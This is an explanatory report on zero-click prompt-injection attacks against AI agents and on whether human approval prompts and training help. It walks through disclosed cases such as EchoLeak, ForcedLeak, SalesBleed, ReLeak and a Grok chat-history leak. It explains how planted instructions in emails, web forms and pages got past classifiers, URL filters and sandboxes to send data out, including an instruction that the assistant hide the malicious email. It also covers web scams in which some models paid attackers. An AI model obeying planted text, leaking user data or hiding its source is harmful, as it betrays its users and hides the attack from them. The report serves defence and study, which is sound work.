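# Securing AI agents against attacks that need no human action

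## How an attack can succeed without anyone clicking or approving

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions over several steps. Agents write and run software, search the web and fill in forms. According to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), companies now also use them to sort email and act on it. An email agent reads text from strangers all day. If an attacker puts instructions for the agent in that text and the agent follows them, the attacker can use whatever access the user gave the agent.

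Much everyday security practice assumes that a person can prevent harm by refusing to act, such as by leaving an attachment unopened or pressing "deny" after reading a warning. But an AI agent can read a message, choose an action and carry it out without a person making any decision.

### What an agent reads

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines agents as hybrid systems that combine AI models with conventional software. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which takes in and produces text. The rest of the agent consists of a memory, a set of tools and the program code that connects the parts. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or reading a file, while execution tools change something by writing files, sending emails or running commands.

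A tool call is the model's request for the application to run one of these operations. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that Claude models emit a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, the application carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Because ordinary software carries out each request, a defender can add a check before the operation runs. But whatever a tool returns, including a web page or a stranger's email, becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next request.

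The model's context holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents, the tool results and the model's own earlier output. These sources deserve very different degrees of trust, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) traces the lack of a hard boundary between instructions and data to this design. Developers tag each stretch of text with its role, such as "user" or "tool". The model is supposed to put the system prompt above the user's request and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Models learn this rule in training, but nothing in their architecture enforces it.

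An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows how weakly role tags control which role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical web text in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise the tag from a model's internal activity. Since only the tag varied, the classifiers could learn nothing else. The researchers then applied them to text that sounded like a user but carried the tag for tool output. In three of the models, the classifiers gave a 79% to 88% probability that this was user text. The same measure also tracked real failures. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. That difference is hard to explain if the tags determine which role the model assigns.

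SQL injection is a related weakness in older software that has mostly been fixed. An attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the structure of the command first, so that the database treats what the visitor typed only as a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) places attacks on agents in the same family and explains why this fix does not carry over. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and training teaches models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent fix. David C argues in *Prompt injection is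 not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that an LLM has no "data" or "instruction" inside it, only a next token to predict. Delimiters and warnings around outside text still help somewhat, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads while working for someone else. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in his CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve him. He can do this without any access to the system. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept in *Not what you've signed up for*, when chatbots had only begun to search the web. Several of the dangers they listed still required the user to act. For example, a hijacked chatbot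 might persuade the user to give up a password. But they also foresaw attacks with no human in the loop, against assistants that read email, have access to personal data and can send messages.

### From an incoming email to an action

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts of an assistant that sorts incoming email: the LLM, the framework that assembles the prompts and runs the tool calls, and the mail service that stores the mailbox.

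Someone sends a message to the user's address. It is plain text with no malware in it, and the mail server accepts it. Some time later the assistant starts its round, either because the user asked for a tidy inbox or because a schedule set it off. The framework hands the model the system prompt, the user's instruction and a list of the available tools. The model requests the new messages. The framework fetches them, using the access that the user granted, and adds their text to the context. Wu and colleagues write what the model now has to go on as a bundle of four parts:

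$$C_t = \langle P_{sys}, I_u, M_t, \Omega \rangle$$

where $t$ numbers the agent's steps, $P_{sys}$ is the system prompt, $I_u$ the user's instruction, $M_t$ the mailbox content available at that step and $\Omega$ the set of mailbox tools. The attacker can write only to $M_t$. The model, however, picks its next action from the whole of $C_t$, and in this basic design no rule outside the model keeps $M_t$ from settling the choice.

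When an assistant sorts an inbox, the model normally sends the framework requests such as filing an invoice under "Finance". If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the user's correspondence and the model follows it, the model sends a request to send an email instead. The framework runs this request too, because it is well formed and uses a tool that the user switched on. The framework then returns the result to the model, and the assistant reports that it has sorted the inbox.

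The model will often ignore the planted instruction and stick to its task, but the attacker can easily send another email. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes between an injection being present and an attack succeeding, and the two need to be counted separately.

### Where a person used to stand

Without the assistant, the same plan would have had to get past people at three points. Someone would have had to open the message, someone to perform or approve the action, and someone would probably have looked at the result.

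User training can stop an attack only if a person sees the suspicious message before it has any effect and can end the attack by ignoring it. An assistant that sorts messages has to read all of them, so a malicious message can affect it before the user sees the message, or even if the user ignores it. The text also doesn't have to look like fraud to a person, or even be visible. Greshake and colleagues found that a chatbot built into a web browser took in instructions that the person viewing the page could not see.

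Approval prompts ask a person to allow an action before the agent takes it. Their protection depends on the software asking whenever it matters, the dialog showing enough to distinguish what the attacker wants from what the user wants, and the person considering the question rather than just clicking it away. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled" and says "there SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation that developers may depart from if they have reasons. Many developers have such reasons, since an assistant that asks about every message saves little work. In 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, in which software instead of the user approves most actions, the default in its coding agent Claude Code for several subscription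 plans, as Willison noted among his posts tagged "lethal-trifecta".

Even a careful user cannot reject a command that an agent runs without asking. Claude Code used to ask for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but it exempted a common network-testing command that could also send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, includes the resulting leak among eleven attacks on real agents.

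The last check is reading the result, but this reveals an attack only if the result shows some trace of it, and an attacker can prevent that. In EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the malicious email included an instruction that the assistant never mention it, so the answer gave the user no sign of where the problem came from (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Even a careful reader would have been too late to stop the leak, because the data had already been sent.

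When no person is present at any of the three points, the attacker's text can still fail to cause harm if the model disregards it or the surrounding software restricts what the agent can do. Wu and colleagues state that the permissions granted to the agent set the limit on an attack's impact.

### Zero-click and one-click attacks

The term "zero-click" comes from phone hacking. *Exploit archaeology* (2022), a forensic history of attacks by the spyware company NSO Group, reserves it for techniques that let a remote attacker run arbitrary code on a device without any interaction from the target. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, contrast this with the one-click attacks of a few years earlier, in which targets received a text message with a link and lost control of the phone only if they followed it. A cautious target could avoid a one-click attack by ignoring the link, but caution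 doesn't help against a zero-click attack because there is nothing to decline.

Attacks on agents rarely need to run foreign code on the victim's device, so the meaning of "zero-click" has shifted. An attack on an agent is zero-click if it needs nothing from the victim beyond ordinary use of the product. It is one-click if the victim must also take one particular step, such as following a link in the agent's answer. EchoLeak went from one-click to zero-click during its discovery. Reddy and Gujral describe an early form in which the data left only when the user clicked, and a final form in which it left as soon as the answer appeared.

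Attacks that need no action beyond ordinary use differ in whether the user must do anything at all. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which the industry uses to rate the severity of software flaws, measures how much a victim must take part. CERT/CC's *User Interaction* lists the three values in the current version. "None" means that no human other than the attacker does anything. "Passive" covers limited, involuntary interaction, and "active" covers specific, conscious steps, or steps that subvert a protection. A mail assistant that runs on a schedule falls under "none". An assistant that fetches the attacker's email only when an employee asks it a question arguably falls under "passive", though the literature on agents calls both zero-click. The line between passive and active matters more to a defender because, as the security company Finite State observes in *All you need is exploit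 maturity*, training can reduce the risk from active interaction, but even a savvy user could not spot and avoid the passive kind.

### Three conditions for data theft

An attacker needs more than a planted instruction to steal data through an agent. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together make the theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate with the outside. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term others have adopted.

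An email assistant meets the first two conditions because the inbox is private and anyone can write to it. The third, a way to send data out, is easier to overlook. Sending mail is an obvious way, but Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request will also work, even if it only loads an image, because the requested address can contain the stolen data. A tool that appears only to read data can therefore exfiltrate it, meaning send it to a place where the attacker can read it. When researchers report such a flaw, vendors usually block that particular route. This does little for users who create the trifecta themselves by combining tools from several suppliers, each harmless enough alone.

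Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but not other damage. An agent needs only the attacker's text and a suitable tool to delete a mailbox or pay a false invoice.

### Who is trusted, and what the attacker controls

A threat model states what a defender protects, what the defender trusts and what the attacker can do. Narisetty and colleagues describe the threat model now standard for agents because, they argue, disagreements over whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. The defender protects the integrity of consequential actions, which are tool calls that change something or send data out, and the confidentiality of the data the agent can access. The system prompt and what the user types are trusted, although a user can paste in a stranger's text without realising what it contains. Everything else is untrusted, including web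 pages, files, emails, tool results, stored memory and messages from other agents.

The attacker controls at least one of these untrusted channels. He knows how the system works, including its defences, and can adapt his text to them, but he cannot alter the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules. For the mail assistant, Wu and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who knows the victim's address and can send email to it but has not broken into the device, the account or the mail server.

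Opinions differ on whether to trust the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as untrusted, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and makes no assumption about whether it resists manipulation or is even benign. On this view, deceiving the model leads to a breach only if nothing outside the model blocks the forbidden action before it happens.

Such a defence relies on ideas that computer security researchers developed in the 1970s. Least privilege means that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. For example, an assistant that sorts mail needs to read and file messages, but not to send or delete them. A reference monitor is a component outside the model that checks each action against a policy before it happens. It must be tamperproof and small enough for people to verify. Complete mediation means that every action must pass through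 the monitor.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Here it includes the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy, the monitor and any labels that record where data came from. Designers try to keep it small because any fault in it can compromise the whole system. People can also weaken security by misreading a permission prompt or writing a policy that allows too much.

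The hardest part of applying this scheme to agents is writing the policy. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent gets a new task with every request, in ordinary language, and the permissions it needs change with the task. A monitor can enforce a policy perfectly and still let the wrong email out if whoever wrote the policy did not foresee the user's request.

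## Documented zero-click vulnerabilities in AI agents

Most public knowledge of zero-click attacks on agents comes from security researchers who broke into products so that the vendors would repair them. They usually report a flaw privately and publish only after the vendor has fixed it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Their reports show that an attack worked on a real product, but not whether criminals also found the flaw. Many of the companies that do this research also sell protection for agents, so they have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Still, a vendor that issues a fix has in effect confirmed the finding.

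### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and puts whatever looks relevant into the model's context. This design, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer from documents it never saw in training. Copilot can read everything the employee can read. But it could not send email by itself, as Reddy and Gujral point out, so it had no obvious way to pass data to an outsider.

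Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the account of Aim Security, the start-up that found the flaw. An attacker sent an employee one email, from any address, containing instructions. The email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and its search retrieved the email. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot as scanning mail in the background, but in both technical accounts the leak starts with an employee's question.

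One of Microsoft's several safeguards was a classifier that screened incoming text for injection attempts. It let the email through because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. Ravia considers such classifiers hard to train because there are few good collections of real injections, and an injection can be about anything, in any tone or language.

Copilot also filtered links to outside sites out of its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. Aim's researchers used this gap to build a working attack, though the employee still had to click the link.

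To remove the click, the researchers used an image instead of a link, since a browser loads images automatically. The page could load images only from approved domains, which did not include an attacker's server, so the researchers searched those domains for a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address for the page. The first one they found worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Another, belonging to Teams, required no action from the employee. The instruction never to mention the email also kept it out of Copilot's source citations.

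The safeguards were each reasonable and failed separately, but none checked whether an outsider's text was determining what happened to internal data. Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to an older problem in operating systems, where a program with few privileges gets a more privileged program to open files for it. In EchoLeak, the outside email's sender had no permission to read the files, but Copilot did and read them on the sender's behalf.

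As far as Aim knows, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Turning these on creates a real boundary, but Copilot will then sometimes miss mail that the employee needed.

Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated before reporting the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. The details came out on 11 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and technology chief, told Goldman that Microsoft's response time was "on the (very) high side", partly because the company had to find the right teams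 and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Microsoft said it had fixed the problem before any customer was affected, and Aim knew of no victims.

Goldman calls EchoLeak the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent, but some earlier attacks may also qualify. Zenity's *Zero Click Attacks When TTPs Resurface Across Platforms* dates the use of automatically loaded images to steal data to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. It also describes a 2024 demonstration against Copilot by Zenity's technology chief as a zero-click compromise. Ravia argues more narrowly that earlier attacks either worked only if the user pointed the chatbot at a malicious source or could take only very limited data.

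Gruss blamed the way agents in general mix trusted and untrusted data. He told Goldman that other products, including Salesforce's Agentforce, could have the same weakness.

### SalesBleed

Companies use Salesforce's Agentforce to build agents that work on their customer records, which include details such as contact information and deal sizes. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports how researchers at Zenity Labs inserted instructions into those records through a public web form. The form, Web-to-Lead, is a standard Salesforce feature that companies can put on their websites to collect prospective customers' details. Each submission goes straight into the customer database, so an attacker could write to it without an account, a password or any contact with an employee.

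*Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes an instruction planted in a Salesforce record that had no effect until an employee asked the AI to process the record. An employee would have had little reason to hesitate, because sales teams want such agents to process new enquiries and this record had arrived the same way as the others.

Zenity used the agent's record-query tool to extract only company names and deal sizes, but noted that the tool could have returned any other data within its reach, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. An agent handling one enquiry hardly needs access to every other customer's data. Narrower permissions would have limited the theft, even with the attacker in full control of the agent.

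Agentforce could display links and images in its answers, which made it possible to send the data out. Salesforce's Trusted URLs safeguard was supposed to remove addresses that the company had not approved. The researchers got around it by sending the data through the domain name system, which computers use to look up a website's address. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026. Salesforce had fully fixed the Trusted URLs bypass by 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September. Poireault mentions no exploitation by criminals.

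According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), besides theft, an attacker could make the agent post phishing messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. A person would still have to fall for such a message, but it would lack the usual warning signs because it would come from the company's own agent in the company's own chat.

### What the fixes closed

Salesforce had begun to enforce Trusted URLs after a very similar attack a year earlier, in 2025. The security company Noma planted instructions through the same Web-to-Lead form and had the agent put customer data into an image request. Particle.news' *Salesforce Patches 'ForcedLeak' in Agentforce After Researchers Expose AI-Driven Data Leak Risk* reports that the request got out because one of the approved domains had expired and the researchers had registered it for about $5. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025. By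 8 September Salesforce had deployed a patch that, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*, prevented agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

This fix did not change the form. In April 2026 another security company, Capsule, disclosed that attackers could extract company data through public forms in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio (OECD, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, 2026). Both vendors issued patches. SalesBleed followed in September. Within a year, three research teams had used public forms to take over Agentforce agents.

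On 3 December 2026, the team that had found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, which had bought Aim, reported three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three began with a malicious email and an ordinary question to Copilot, and the victim did not have to open the message, click a link or approve a permission (Pixel Magazine, *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos*, 2026).

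*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) describes how data left Copilot in each of the three attacks. In the first, Copilot put the data into the address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service then fetched. In another, Copilot saved a document with a link containing the data, and a background process at Microsoft later followed the link. The most direct attack used Copilot's ability to run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection, but the researchers found a way to send data out of it. Microsoft rated this flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) points out that the sandbox was documented as blocking outgoing traffic, so customers who had read the documentation would have relied on that protection.

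Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw within about seven weeks and the other two in roughly twelve to sixteen. It made the fixes on its own servers, as it had with EchoLeak. Cato knows of no exploitation.

| Flaw | Way in | Way out | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (Copilot) | Email | Image fetched by a Teams service | May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak (Agentforce) | Public web form | Image request to an expired but approved domain | By 8 September 2025 |
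| SalesBleed (Agentforce) | Public web form | Domain name lookups | 18 August 2026 |
| ReLeak, code (Copilot) | Email | Code running in a sandbox | 17 September 2026 |
| ReLeak, files (Copilot) | Email | Link in a saved document | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, images (Copilot) | Email | Image fetched by a Bing service | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft and Salesforce closed particular routes for getting data out of their products, but outside text could still take control of the agents, and later attacks used other routes. Cato says that Microsoft's protections against injection failed to block any of the three new attacks, and that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

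There is a case for blocking the routes by which data can leave an agent, because engineers can test whether a route is blocked, while nobody has shown how to make a model reliably ignore planted instructions. But the number of routes grows as the product gains features. Faisal observes that Copilot's newer abilities, such as writing files and running code, each added another way for data to leave. The Bing leak is harder to excuse because it closely resembles the Teams leak of the year before. In both, an image request went to a trusted Microsoft service, which then contacted an outside server. Either Microsoft didn't check its other approved services for the same behaviour after EchoLeak, or it checked and missed one.

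The repeated findings partly reflect where researchers look. Cato's team already knew Copilot well from EchoLeak, and both products are attractive targets because they hold so much business data. Other assistants may have just as many flaws that nobody has looked for. Zenity's researchers warn of the same risk in any agent that combines what are in effect the three ingredients of Willison's lethal trifecta.

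### Flaws that stayed open

The Copilot and Agentforce flaws were patched, but not every vendor has agreed to a fix. On 9 February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop app to other software. According to the headline, Anthropic declined to fix it. When a vendor refuses a fix, users have to protect themselves by choosing which extensions to install and what to connect to them. Unlike approving an individual action, they make this choice once, before any malicious content has arrived, and cannot know what the agent will later read.

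xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, had not fixed a reported leak two months after hearing of it. Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026) describes an attack in which a user asks Grok to summarise a web page and the page's author receives the user's chat history, with no click and no warning. Grok had access to earlier conversations and to a tool that could contact the internet. Filters that screen incoming text didn't recognise the planted instructions, and nothing in the surrounding software checked where the data in an outgoing request had come from. The security company reported the flaw in June 2026, could still reproduce it on 19 August and published the next day, withholding the working attack.

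Adversa departed from the usual practice by publishing its findings before a fix. Its stated reason was to let defenders build extra protection. It advises changing the software around the model to hold back tool calls whose contents derive from fetched pages and to record where data came from. Most people who chat with Grok can do neither, since xAI runs that software. Until xAI acts, their only real precaution is to avoid giving Grok pages they don't trust.

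That precaution also shows how loosely the term "zero-click" is used. The Grok attack counts as zero-click because summarising a page is ordinary use, but the user chooses the page, and a cautious user might avoid it. Ravia's stricter standard excludes attacks that need the user to point the assistant at a malicious source, so EchoLeak qualifies and the Grok leak doesn't. Email is harder to defend because the attacker delivers the text directly and the assistant's own search retrieves it.

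### When a click was still needed

SearchLeak, another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, needed one click from the victim. It put much the same data at risk as EchoLeak, including the victim's inbox and files in Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint storage services. *Hackers turn Microsoft 365 Copilot into a one-click data theft tool* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reports that Varonis, a security company, discovered the flaw and chained three bugs together.

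Security training might have prevented that click, but once the employee clicked, they had no more control over what Copilot retrieved and sent than an EchoLeak victim had. The need for a click is not much reassurance, because Aim's researchers also started with a one-click attack and developed it into EchoLeak, which needs no click.

In July 2026, Manifold Security published research on a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). The assistant waits for the user to click before it runs one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could fake one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. The attack involves no injected text, but the victim must already have installed the malicious extension, so it isn't zero-click in the sense that EchoLeak is.

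Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical once the user had turned on a setting called "Act without asking", which lets Claude read the data silently. The researchers apparently thought that having Claude ask first made the attack less dangerous but still serious. The flaw also shows that software has to verify consent as well as request it. Anthropic had designed the tasks to begin with a human decision, but another program could supply that decision instead.

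### Attempts in the wild

Microsoft and the finders of EchoLeak and ReLeak have said that they know of no victims. This is reassuring, but less so than it would be for ordinary phishing, because people often notice that they have fallen for a phishing email or report one they receive. A zero-click attack gives the victim little to notice. Reddy and Gujral write that an EchoLeak victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The vendor's own logs are therefore the main place where traces could turn up, and outsiders cannot check how thoroughly a vendor has searched them.

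The OECD's AI incident monitor classes the flaws that Capsule found in Copilot Studio and Agentforce as an incident on the grounds that somebody exploited them in practice. But the entry is partly machine-written and describes only a security company's discovery and two patches, so it is weak evidence that criminals used the flaws.

Web campaigns provide better evidence that criminals are attempting these attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports two that the security company Zscaler documented. In both, the attackers pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them, and hid instructions from human visitors. One site posed as documentation for a software library and told coding agents that they had to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The other imitated DeBank,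 a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed agents to treat it as the genuine site.

Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent, running it with 26 different models. Four models made the fraudulent payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service. No model made this mistake when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

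These results come from a sandbox, and Mascellino reports no confirmed payment by an agent in real use. An agent without access to money could not have paid, whichever model it ran on. A four-in-26 failure rate would still be enough for a scam like this, because a web page costs almost nothing to keep online and the attacker doesn't need any particular agent to fall for it. The scam also didn't need private data or a hidden way to send it out, so Microsoft's and Salesforce's fixes to the routes by which data could leave their systems would not have stopped it.

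The known criminal attempts are much cruder than the researchers' attacks. Aim's team had to study one product for months to get past its defences, while the web campaigns only placed text where agents might read it. Nobody has publicly documented a criminal attack as elaborate as EchoLeak, but one could have gone unreported, since the criminal would have good reason to hide it and the victim might never notice.

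## What user training and approval prompts were worth

An agent's user knows what they meant by a request, which no automatic check can look up. Anthropic encountered this problem while building auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than an employee wanted. The automatic checker let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, if an employee tells the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the checker has to infer whether that includes permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

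A person can also be held responsible for a decision. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that developers are responsible for both the code an agent writes and what the agent does while writing it. Someone who would have to explain a deleted database to colleagues has a good reason to read the command before approving it.

The case for human approval is strongest when an action can't be undone. A developer who dislikes an agent's code can restore the old version, but can't take back a sent email or a leaked password. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the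 entire C drive.

Human reviewers have also caught what software missed. *VerificAgent* (2025) reports a test of an agent that keeps rules for itself in a memory file. Two automated filters missed 13 of 60 planted bad rules, including one never to ask before deleting old file versions. The reviewers found and removed all 13. But the test was small, and the reviewers were checking the memory file as a separate task, whereas people get approval prompts while they are busy with something else.

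### Phishing training and browser warnings

In the usual form of phishing training, an employer sends employees fake phishing emails and shows a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a 2023 trial at UC San Diego Health. The hospital group randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to none, and used ten different fake emails over eight months.

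Employees in the trained groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often than those without training. The choice of email mattered far more, with about 1.8% of recipients falling for a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of all employees clicked at least once. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no visible difference, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

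Few people received much training. Only those who clicked a phishing link saw a lesson, and more than half of the visits to the lesson page lasted under ten seconds. Employees who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish a lesson may be more careful anyway.

Two other large studies found that lessons given after someone clicks on a fake phishing email can backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and concluded that such training can make people more susceptible to phishing. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees across 17 campaigns. They estimate that a click together with its lesson raised the chance of clicking on the next fake email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.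 They attribute this to people being emboldened by clicking without consequences. Lessons that appealed to emotion or explicitly urged people to report suspicious messages largely removed the effect, so better design might make some of this training worthwhile.

Lain and colleagues had more success with putting warnings on emails and asking employees to report suspicious ones. Reporting works even if most people are careless, because a few attentive employees can alert the security team, but it helps less when an AI assistant reads the mail before any employee does.

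Browser warnings have a better record than user training. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt examined more than 25 million Firefox and Chrome warnings. Users clicked past only a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's, though they clicked past a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encryption. So people often heed warnings. But a malware warning fills the page, explains the threat and is very rarely a false alarm, whereas an agent's approval prompts interrupt the user repeatedly, nearly always about something harmless.

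### How people answer an agent's prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic previously reported 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97% is weak evidence by itself, because a perfectly attentive person might approve nearly as many requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automatic reviewer, for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that approves about 99% of requests. In the paper's illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval, and the reviewer refused seven of those. If the reviewer was right, a person doing the same job would have had to find about one bad request in every hundred.

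The rejected plans show that users will say no when given something they can judge. But a user can reject a plan because it is clumsy, not because they see any danger in it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. 65% said they do so when the agent misunderstands the task, and only 34% cited a risky or destructive command. Developers seem to supervise agents mainly to get good work out of them, which takes a different kind of attention from catching an attack.

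What users do to avoid the prompts is better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

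Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habits inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users had allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file permanently allowed a command that launches the agent with no checks. These users work at an AI company, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to fully explain their habits.

In surveys, people describe themselves as somewhat more careful. Salerno and colleagues found that 47.7% say they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third say they have become less careful over time. Among the developers whom Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. Even among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% do, so careful review of code does not reliably extend to the agent's actions.

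Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Knowledge may not be what made people less careful, since heavy users may differ in other ways. But neither this finding nor the annual course in San Diego supports the idea that an awareness course would make developers review actions more carefully before approving them.

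*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) attributes part of the problem to how many things users must do at once. While pursuing their own goal, they must also judge whether each step is accurate and safe and foresee what it might lead to. People who adopted an agent to save effort are unlikely to do all of that hundreds of times a day.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Approval rates can't show how many dangerous requests people let through, because nobody knows how many requests were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment using commands it knew to be dangerous. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt.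 Approving it caused no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared it with the verdict of auto mode's checker on the same command.

The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%), and the checker blocked it in 937 (89%). In 800 cases the checker blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six the tester refused one that the checker allowed. By subtraction, both stopped the command in 137 cases (143 − 6), and neither did in 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

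| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

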